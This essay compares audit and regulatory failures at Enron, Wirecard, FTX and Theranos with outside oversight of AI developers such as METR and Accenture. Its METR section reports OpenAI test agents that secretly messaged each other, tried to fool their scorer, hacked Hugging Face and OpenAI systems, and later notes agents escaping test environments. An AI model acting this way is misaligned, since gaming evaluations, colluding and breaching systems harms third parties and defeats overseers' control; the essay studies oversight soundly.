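Meta has a similar arrangement for a data centre in Louisiana. In 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture that owns it, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta rents the building and guarantees part of its future value. Google DeepMind has less need for such deals because its parent company owns the chips and data centres.

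Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticised OpenAI's "circular spending arrangements" as a possible danger to the whole economy, and suggested that the company was preparing to seek government guarantees. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees for its data centres. The same month Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and invests in several of them, told analysts that, unlike Enron, it did not use special-purpose entities to hide debt or inflate revenue.

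Nvidia's answer deals with fraud, but this kind of financing can cause losses even when everyone is honest. In the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent lent money to young telephone companies to buy its products. The customers and the equipment were real, and Lucent's sales grew quickly. When the boom ended, many borrowers failed. One, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

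## Why did the auditors approve the accounts, and who checks AI developers?

Investors could not inspect Enron's partnerships or Wirecard's trust accounts, so they relied on auditors who could. Auditors and law firms act as gatekeepers, outside professionals whose approval other people rely on. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron, Wirecard and FTX. Theranos gave investors no audited accounts during the years it raised most of its money.

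A company pays its own auditor and can replace it. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts therefore risks losing the client at once, but one who approves bad accounts suffers only if somebody finds out. Large firms also have a reputation to protect, which should usually matter more than any single fee. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and about $9 billion a year from all its clients, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain from a false opinion. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, depended heavily on that one client for his standing at Andersen.

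### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Of the $52 million, $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, so it was auditing arrangements it had advised on. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen.

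The consulting fees drew most of the blame after the collapse, but the evidence against such fees in general is mixed. Mark DeFond and two other accounting researchers found in 2002 that auditors who earned a lot from non-audit work were no less likely than others to warn that a client might fail. The audit fee alone gives a firm a reason to keep its client happy.

Andersen gave way to Enron several times. In 1997 its staff proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's profit by $51 million. Enron refused to make them. Andersen approved the accounts anyway on the ground that the sum was too small to matter, although Enron's net profit that year was $105 million. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm had compared the corrections with Enron's profit in a normal year.

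In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They considered whether fees that might reach $100 million a year would make the firm look dependent on Enron, and decided to keep the client. The next month Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was a specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

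Andersen began destroying documents that autumn. On 12 October an in-house lawyer, Nancy Temple, reminded colleagues by email of the firm's policy on discarding papers it no longer needed. On 23 October, after the SEC had begun questioning Enron, Duncan told his team to follow the policy. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails until 9 November, the day after Andersen received a subpoena from the SEC. Nobody disputed that they had destroyed the documents, but the Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong.

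### EY at Wirecard

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for almost a decade. On paper, partner companies in Asia generated half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, so the business done through them needed more checking than any other.

An auditor normally confirms a cash balance by writing to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. If the client or its trustee supplies the answer instead, they can forge it. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for about three years EY had not asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to confirm accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money. EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. When the Philippine banks were asked in 2020, the deception was exposed within days.

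The German parliament's committee of inquiry appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach of the audit firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's audits of Wirecard. His team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. They found that EY had missed signs of fraud in the audits for 2014 to 2016 and accepted executives' spoken assurances on key questions.

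Wirecard's data for 2018 were not detailed enough to trace individual payments through its partners. EY checked the revenue from these partners only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, and did not fully examine the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo.

EY has repeatedly said that the fraud deceived it and that its staff worked professionally and in good faith. Forged documents can fool a competent auditor, but KPMG received some of the same kinds of documents and would not confirm the partner business. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, so the fee cannot fully explain the difference. KPMG was specifically asked to test the allegations and had no earlier opinions to defend, while EY would have had to admit that it might have been wrong for years.

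In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. EY's fine was tiny for a firm of its size, and the ban probably cost the firm far more.

### FTX's two auditors and Theranos's missing accounts

FTX split its audits between two fairly small American firms. Armanino audited the U.S. exchange, and Prager Metis audited the much larger international one. Both firms approved the accounts for 2020 and 2021.

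Neither audit firm gave an opinion on FTX's internal controls, the procedures that should stop someone from moving money without permission. Private companies do not have to commission such an opinion. John Ray, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, could find no audited accounts for Alameda. An auditor who saw both companies' accounts could have compared what Alameda owed with what it could repay.

The SEC alleged that Prager Metis did not understand the risk that Alameda posed and wrongly claimed that its FTX audits met professional standards. In 2024 the firm agreed to pay $1.95 million to settle that case and another about its independence, without admitting the allegations.

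Theranos's investors could have insisted on seeing audited accounts before they paid. The family of Betsy DeVos, later the US education secretary, invested $100 million in 2014. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified that the family's firm had not hired outside experts to assess the technology. The firm had also not approached Walgreens, because it feared that Elizabeth Holmes would shut it out of the deal.

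Investors did see what looked like outside approval. Holmes sent out favourable reports on the technology that carried the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough. Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logos.

### The law firms

Enron was the largest client of the Houston law firm Vinson & Elkins, which advised on several of Andrew Fastow's partnerships and on how to describe them to shareholders. In August 2001, after an employee warned Kenneth Lay about the accounting, Enron asked the same firm to investigate. Enron and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting, even though the warning was about that accounting. On 15 October the lawyers reported that they saw no need for a wider investigation, though they warned that the deals looked bad. Enron announced a large quarterly loss the next day.

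Powers and colleagues thought Vinson & Elkins should have been more critical of Enron's disclosures. The firm denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2006 to pay $30 million to Enron's bankruptcy estate.

FTX had close ties to the Californian law firm Fenwick & West, where two of its senior in-house lawyers had worked. Robert Cleary, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, described those ties in his 2024 report, along with Fenwick's work on companies and agreements that FTX's insiders used. Customers have sued Fenwick, which denies that it knew of the fraud. Lawyers who set up a company often cannot see the money that later passes through it, so the case against Fenwick depends on what its lawyers knew.

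Sullivan & Cromwell had advised FTX before the collapse and then became its main law firm in the bankruptcy. Critics feared that the firm would be investigating its own past work, as Vinson & Elkins had done. Cleary largely exonerated the firm, finding no evidence that it had known of the fraud or ignored clear signs of it.

### Who checks an AI developer's claims about safety?

Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic all publish accounts that an outside firm has audited. The auditor might check whether customers paid Anthropic the revenue it reported. It gives no opinion on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the developer has tested for that properly.

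Third-party evaluators come closest to filling this gap. The best known is METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. The British government's AI Security Institute has also tested models from several developers under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator.

| | Who pays | Who grants access | What it may publish | Can it withhold a required approval? |
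|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company | The company | The company, which the law obliges to have an audit | A formal opinion every year | Yes |
| METR | Donors, while developers supply free use of models | The developer, by choice | Its conclusions, subject to the developer's redactions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer, by choice | Selected findings, without confidential details | No |
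| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard | No |

The last column matters most. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal became public, because lenders would not support a listed company without approved accounts. METR can publish a critical report, but no developer needs its approval to release a model.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need any one developer's fees, but it does need developers' permission to study their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. xAI did not take part.

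### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study what the agents had done. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer for their test worked so that they could fool it.

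OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed date from then or later. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

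In July, METR had called for investigations into what drove such misbehaviour and how those motives arose in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's narrower terms covered the agents' reasoning during the attack but not how training had produced it. Enron had similarly excluded the accounting from Vinson & Elkins's review. METR, however, published the limits of its review alongside its findings.

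METR handled its evidence better than EY did at Wirecard in at least one respect: it checked whether the records it had been given were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether its records included the agents that had written them. It estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Auditors use much the same method to find out whether a client has left something out.

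METR still depended on OpenAI for the messages and the records. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut that model down and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered the other 5 percent or so of the attacking agents. The researchers noticed that it often described the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Checking the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced that risk.

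OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it about $400,000 worth of computing on its models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it allowed METR to print only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version of the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the text.

The researchers were unusually open about a subtler pressure. They knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Their conflict is close to the auditor's, except that an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill loses the chance to examine that developer again, rather than a fee.

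Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI for the investigation's narrow scope and short visits. One argued that nobody should call the report independent while OpenAI could redact it and decide whether METR could return, and suggested that the law require developers to accept investigations of serious incidents. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data. Both points are fair. The report contained much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word on most of what METR could not examine.

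That includes OpenAI's own report on the incident, published the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR's work informed the company's analysis and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims, so METR's involvement was not comparable to an auditor's approval of a company's accounts.

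### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic retained this commitment in its registration statement but made other steps to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry.

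The comparison with banks is weak because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which the former Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano founded. An accounting firm would have to keep staff with close personal ties to a client away from that client's audit. This is harder in AI evaluation because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked or socialised together.

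Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying for the work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a fee and a wider business relationship to protect, much as Andersen did with Enron.

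A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it was large enough to survive without Enron. The Accenture partners who run the project may care more about keeping Anthropic as a client than the firm as a whole does.

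METR is more independent, because it takes no payment from Anthropic. Six of its staff received Anthropic equipment and access to internal tools in October. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review of its August 2026 risk report, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that the company had redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still require METR to remove some sensitive details, as *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported.

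The first large assessment tested that distinction. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

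That explanation is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because the evidence needed to check it is missing. Evaluators now see more than they used to, so more of what they see is secret.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. By contrast, Andersen's staff wrote their doubts about Enron in private notes and emails, which shareholders read only after the collapse.

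### Proposals for independent AI audits

AI companies have promised more checks of this kind. Signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means in practice.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. A developer would make specific claims about the safety of its models, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. A claim such as "our monitoring would catch a model that tried to copy itself" gives evaluators something definite to test, which access alone does not. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that besides access, evaluators need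 expertise and repeatable tests.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the break-in, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules and ask a bank how much money is in an account, whereas an AI evaluator often has to start by deciding what to measure. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish more of the evidence, which conflicts with their wish to keep research secrets from rivals.

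Changing who pays would be easier. Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the evaluator, so no evaluator would have to please a developer to get its next job.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central pool and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment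 changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the payment. The repeat measurements were probably important. They would also be the hardest part to copy at an AI developer, because a second evaluator would need the same secret evidence and an agreed way to measure the risk.

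## Did political donations and access keep regulators away?

Regulators don't need a company's fees or permission, so they should find it easier than auditors or AI evaluators to ask unwelcome questions. But politicians set regulators' powers and budgets and choose their leaders, and companies can court politicians. Enron and FTX gave politicians millions of dollars, while Theranos gave little but cultivated powerful people. American regulators acted late or not at all in all three cases. The companies' influence may have held them back, or they may have lacked authority over the part of the business where the deception occurred, or the staff to examine it.

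### What Enron's money bought

Enron made about $5.8 million in political donations from 1989 onward, 73 percent of it to Republicans, according to CBS News' *Follow The Enron Money*. More than 250 members of Congress received some of the money. Enron spent far more on lobbying, budgeting $37.2 million for government affairs in 1999 alone, according to internal papers cited in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission’s Oversight of Enron* (2002).

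Enron and its employees were the biggest donors of George W. Bush's career, having given him $736,800 since 1993. That figure comes from the House Committee on Government Reform's *Bush Administration Contacts with Enron* (2002), in which Democratic staff counted at least 112 contacts between the company and the administration in 2001. The count is rough because it includes events such as the White House Easter egg roll but leaves out meetings with Enron's outside lobbyists.

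In January 2001 Kenneth Lay sent the incoming Bush administration a list of seven candidates for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and gas markets. Bush appointed two of them, Pat Wood and Nora Brownell, and later made Wood chairman. But Wood had run the Texas utility regulator while Bush was governor, so he might well have got the job without Lay's help.

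At the time, electricity prices in California had soared, partly because Enron's traders were manipulating the market. Enron campaigned against price caps, and Lay discussed the crisis with Vice President Dick Cheney in April 2001. FERC was slow to investigate individual traders, which suited Enron, but in June it extended price caps across the western states. The Senate committee's Democratic staff thought it "impossible to know" how much the lobbying had influenced FERC, which may simply have shared Enron's faith in markets.

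Enron's clearest success was with energy derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a commodity such as gas. In November 1992, Enron and other companies asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to exempt these contracts from most of its rules. Its chairwoman, Wendy Gramm, started the process and resigned in January 1993. She joined Enron's board five weeks later, and the exemption became final that April. Enron paid her at least $915,000 over the following years, according to *Blind Faith*, by the campaign group Public Citizen.

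Congress wrote the exemption into law in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill, which also covered electronic trading systems such as Enron's. A year earlier, four federal financial agencies had recommended a similar exemption for financial contracts, but a Treasury Department summary shows that they left out commodities in limited supply, whose prices traders can manipulate more easily. Congress therefore went further than the agencies had advised. Congressional staff sometimes called the energy provision the "Enron Point", according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *How Lax Regulation and Inadequate Oversight Contributed to the Enron Collapse* (2002).

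This is good evidence that lobbying helped shape the law, but much weaker evidence that it hid the fraud. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act* (Jickling, 2003) explains that some rules against fraud and manipulation still applied to energy contracts. The exemption also did not change Enron's duty to report its debts honestly, and the false accounting for Chewco began three years before the law passed. CFTC officials with more power over Enron's trading might have noticed that something was wrong, but nobody has shown that they would have.

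Enron's political access did not save it. In the autumn of 2001 Lay telephoned the Treasury and commerce secretaries about the company's troubles. Enron's president, Greg Whalley, called a senior Treasury official six or eight times to ask the government to press banks for more credit. The administration did not intervene. At a February 2002 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Collapse of Enron* (2005), senators from both parties denounced Lay to his face, and one compared him to the swindler Charles Ponzi.

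### Why the SEC did not review Enron's last reports

The SEC reviewed none of Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) offers workload as an explanation. About 330 SEC staff handled the filings of more than 17,000 companies, and in the 2001 financial year they properly reviewed only 16 percent of annual reports. They gave priority to companies selling shares for the first time, whose filings had risen from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000.

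The SEC aimed to review each company every three years, counting from the end of the last review. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so the next review was not due until 2002.

The SEC does not appear to have treated Enron more gently than other companies, as one would expect if influence had kept the regulator away. In the previous three years, it had not reviewed the annual reports of more than half of all listed companies. Enron also made little effort to influence the SEC. It appears to have given the agency its views on a major policy matter only once, and only one of the 112 contacts counted for 2001 was with the SEC.

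An SEC review might not have found the fraud, because staff normally read a filing without checking its figures against the company's records. But Enron's report for 2000 mentioned the deals with Andrew Fastow's partnership, without naming him, and every specialist the Senate staff consulted thought such deals generally deserved questions.

Regulators who investigated could still miss the problem. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, FERC looked into Enron's trading business in 2001 and concluded in August that the company was in no danger of failing.

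Splitting authority between FERC and the SEC weakened oversight further. Enron owned wind farms that could sell power on favourable terms only if no utility company owned more than half of them, and Enron had bought a utility. In 2000 it asked the SEC for an exemption. Under FERC's rules, applying in good faith was enough to keep the favourable terms. FERC assumed good faith without checking, and the SEC did not check either. The SEC took about two and a half years to schedule a hearing, by which time Enron was bankrupt.

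Republican staff described this gap in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *FERC and its Oversight of Enron Corp*. They also argued that closer attention from FERC would not necessarily have exposed Enron sooner, because FERC had no duty to examine the company's overall finances. As members of the president's party, they had a reason to play down Enron's influence, and Democrats had a reason to stress it, but both sides agreed that FERC had been far too passive in 2000 and early 2001.

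Thin staffing can itself result from politics. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed barring accounting firms from certain consulting work for companies they audited. Members of Congress threatened to cut the agency's budget, and the SEC adopted a weaker rule. Lay, at Arthur Andersen's urging, had written to Levitt opposing the proposal, but the accounting industry did most of the lobbying. A regulator that fears for its budget may avoid confronting an industry even if no single company has bought favours.

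### FTX's donations and the bill it wanted

Sam Bankman-Fried openly gave about $40 million to campaigns and political groups for the 2022 elections, mostly to help Democrats. His colleague Ryan Salame gave more than $20 million to Republicans, and Nishad Singh gave several million to Democrats and liberal causes. Prosecutors said that Salame and Singh were straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names. This let Bankman-Fried support both parties without appearing to.

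Prosecutors said the political donations totaled more than $100 million and included money stolen from FTX's customers. They dropped the campaign-finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, so no jury ruled on that charge.

FTX wanted the CFTC, rather than the larger and stricter SEC, to regulate cryptocurrency trading. It backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill of August 2022 that would have given the CFTC this power. FTX supported the bill even though it would also have required exchanges to protect customers' assets, which FTX was secretly failing to do. Bankman-Fried may have hoped to make up the shortfall before any law took effect, or he may mainly have wanted to look responsible. After the collapse, he told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that his public support for regulation had been "just PR".

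FTX gained access to regulators, but when it collapsed the CFTC had not approved its application to change how it handled derivatives trades, and the bill had not passed. Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told senators that he and his staff had met FTX's people ten times in 14 months, mostly about that application. In March 2022, eight members of Congress, several of whom had received donations from FTX staff, questioned the SEC's requests for information from cryptocurrency companies. There is no evidence that the SEC dropped an inquiry into FTX as a result.

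Gaps in jurisdiction explain more than donations and access do. FTX's main exchange was based in the Bahamas and officially did not accept American customers. The CFTC did oversee one of the group's American subsidiaries, LedgerX, which had to keep customers' money separate from its own, and that money was still there after the bankruptcy. This is only one comparison, and LedgerX was much smaller than the main exchange, but it suggests that ordinary supervision could work even inside Bankman-Fried's group.

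Two agencies did act, but on narrower matters, and neither was examining what Alameda owed. In August 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, told FTX's American exchange to stop suggesting that the agency insured customers' money. By October, the Texas securities regulator was investigating FTX's interest-paying accounts.

### Theranos's friends and the gap in laboratory rules

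Elizabeth Holmes gave little to politicians, but she sought out people with influence. In 2012 David Shoemaker, an army specialist in medical regulation, doubted that Theranos could use its device on soldiers without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and he consulted the agency. Holmes complained to General James Mattis, who commanded American forces in the Middle East at the time and later joined her board. Mattis asked his staff how to get past the obstacle, but the army never used the device to treat soldiers.

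Theranos had more success in Arizona, where it offered its tests in Walgreens stores. In April 2015 the state passed a law, which the company had lobbied for, that let patients order laboratory tests without a doctor. The law opened a larger market and removed one possible check, because a doctor who knows a patient may notice an implausible result. It did not relax laboratory standards.

That July, Vice President Joe Biden toured a Theranos site and praised it as the laboratory of the future. His visit was good publicity, but there is no sign that it delayed the federal inspectors, who arrived about two months later.

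Theranos's main advantage was a gap in the rules that it had not created. The FDA reviews test kits sold to laboratories, but for decades it mostly did not regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) inspects laboratories but does not approve each new test before patients can buy it. Theranos used its device only in its own laboratory, so it could sell most of its tests before any federal agency had checked their accuracy. Thousands of other laboratories benefited from the same gap. Holmes spoke in favour of FDA review, and the agency cleared one Theranos test, for herpes, in July 2015.

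Deception also helped keep regulators away. According to John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos, the company steered a state inspector in 2013 towards a laboratory with conventional machines and away from the one with its own devices.

Theranos's board of former statesmen did not prevent federal officials from acting effectively once they looked closely. In late summer 2015 FDA inspectors judged the company's tiny blood tube to be an uncleared medical device, and Theranos stopped using it for all but the herpes test. That autumn CMS inspectors, who had received a complaint from a former employee, found dangerous problems in the California laboratory. In July 2016 CMS banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

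### Research on lobbying and detection

Influence appears to matter more in broader research than in these three cases. Yu and Yu (2008), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large American frauds discovered between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied kept their frauds hidden 117 days longer on average, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to detect them. Fraudulent companies also spent 29 percent more on lobbying during the years of the fraud than in other years.

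The delay remained after the researchers allowed for company size and industry. But they could study only frauds that somebody eventually found, and the lobbying figures did not separate efforts to influence regulators from other efforts, such as seeking a tax break. The average delay of 117 days would also explain less than a tenth of the more than four years that Enron's accounts were false.

Directors with political connections may also matter. *Former Members of the US Congress and Fraud Enforcement* reports that fraud stayed hidden longer at companies with former members of Congress on their boards, and that those companies paid lower penalties. Theranos had two former members of Congress on its board. Another study, described in the Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012), linked campaign contributions to milder penalties for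 executives. The long prison sentences of Jeffrey Skilling and Bankman-Fried do not fit that pattern well.

### What AI developers and their leaders spend

People and companies in AI have spent far more on elections than Enron did. Much of the money has gone to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Donor | Main recipient | Amount | Purpose |
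|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | Elect candidates who favour light, national AI rules |
| The Brockmans | MAGA Inc. | $25 million in 2025 | Support President Trump |
| Meta | Its own super PACs | About $65 million committed by early 2026 | Elect friendly state politicians |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Support candidates who favour AI safeguards |
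| Elon Musk | America PAC and other groups | More than $250 million in 2024 | Elect Trump and other Republicans |

The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. All of these donors gave under their own names, and unlike with FTX, there is no evidence that any of them used customers' money. Google has relied more on conventional lobbying.

Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also funds, raised about $125 million in 2025 to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. One early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, while a group linked to Public First Action spent money to support him. Voters who saw the attacks may not have learned that the dispute was about AI regulation.

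The industry has mainly asked Congress to override state AI laws. Developers argue, with some reason, that they cannot easily build a different model for each state. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing strong rules of its own, developers could face almost no rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order could not repeal them, so the industry still needed Congress.

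In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. That would be hard to prove before a release, when the developer holds most of the evidence. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

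Like FTX, Anthropic is asking for regulation on terms it has helped to write. This does not make it dishonest, since companies often know the most about how a rule would work in practice. But its request for regulation and its donation to a group that favours safeguards are weak evidence of whether the bill is strong enough.

Musk has had the most direct influence over regulators. In early 2025 he led the government's cost-cutting effort, which reduced the staff of agencies that oversee his companies, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That agency still opened a new investigation of Tesla's driving software in October 2025.

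### The official inquiries into AI developers

No federal agency has a general duty to approve AI models before release, much as none had to approve most of Theranos's tests, so federal inaction is weak evidence of political influence. But influence and gaps in jurisdiction are harder to separate in AI than in the SEC's treatment of Enron, because donors are spending money to affect whether those gaps are closed.

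State attorneys general can act without waiting for Congress by using general consumer-protection laws. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed for its public offering, 42 of them were investigating the company. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, the treatment of children and internal policies (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond constructively and already had safeguards for users (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026). Earlier that month, Florida had sued OpenAI over two shootings whose suspects had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them.

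State officials also acted after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 2026). In November, California sued the company, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). None of these actions is a finding of wrongdoing, but they show that OpenAI's size and its president's donations have not kept state officials away.

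In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to shut off two of its models to users abroad, for national security reasons. The order may have reflected what those models could do rather than Anthropic's lack of a donor like Brockman. To show favouritism, one would need a case in which the government spared an equally capable model made by a donor's company.

European regulators are less exposed to American campaign money. They have opened investigations into Grok over antisemitic and sexualised content. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover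 or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the EU's AI law exempts research, which might put the tests outside the Commission's authority.

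## Why did the German state defend Wirecard?

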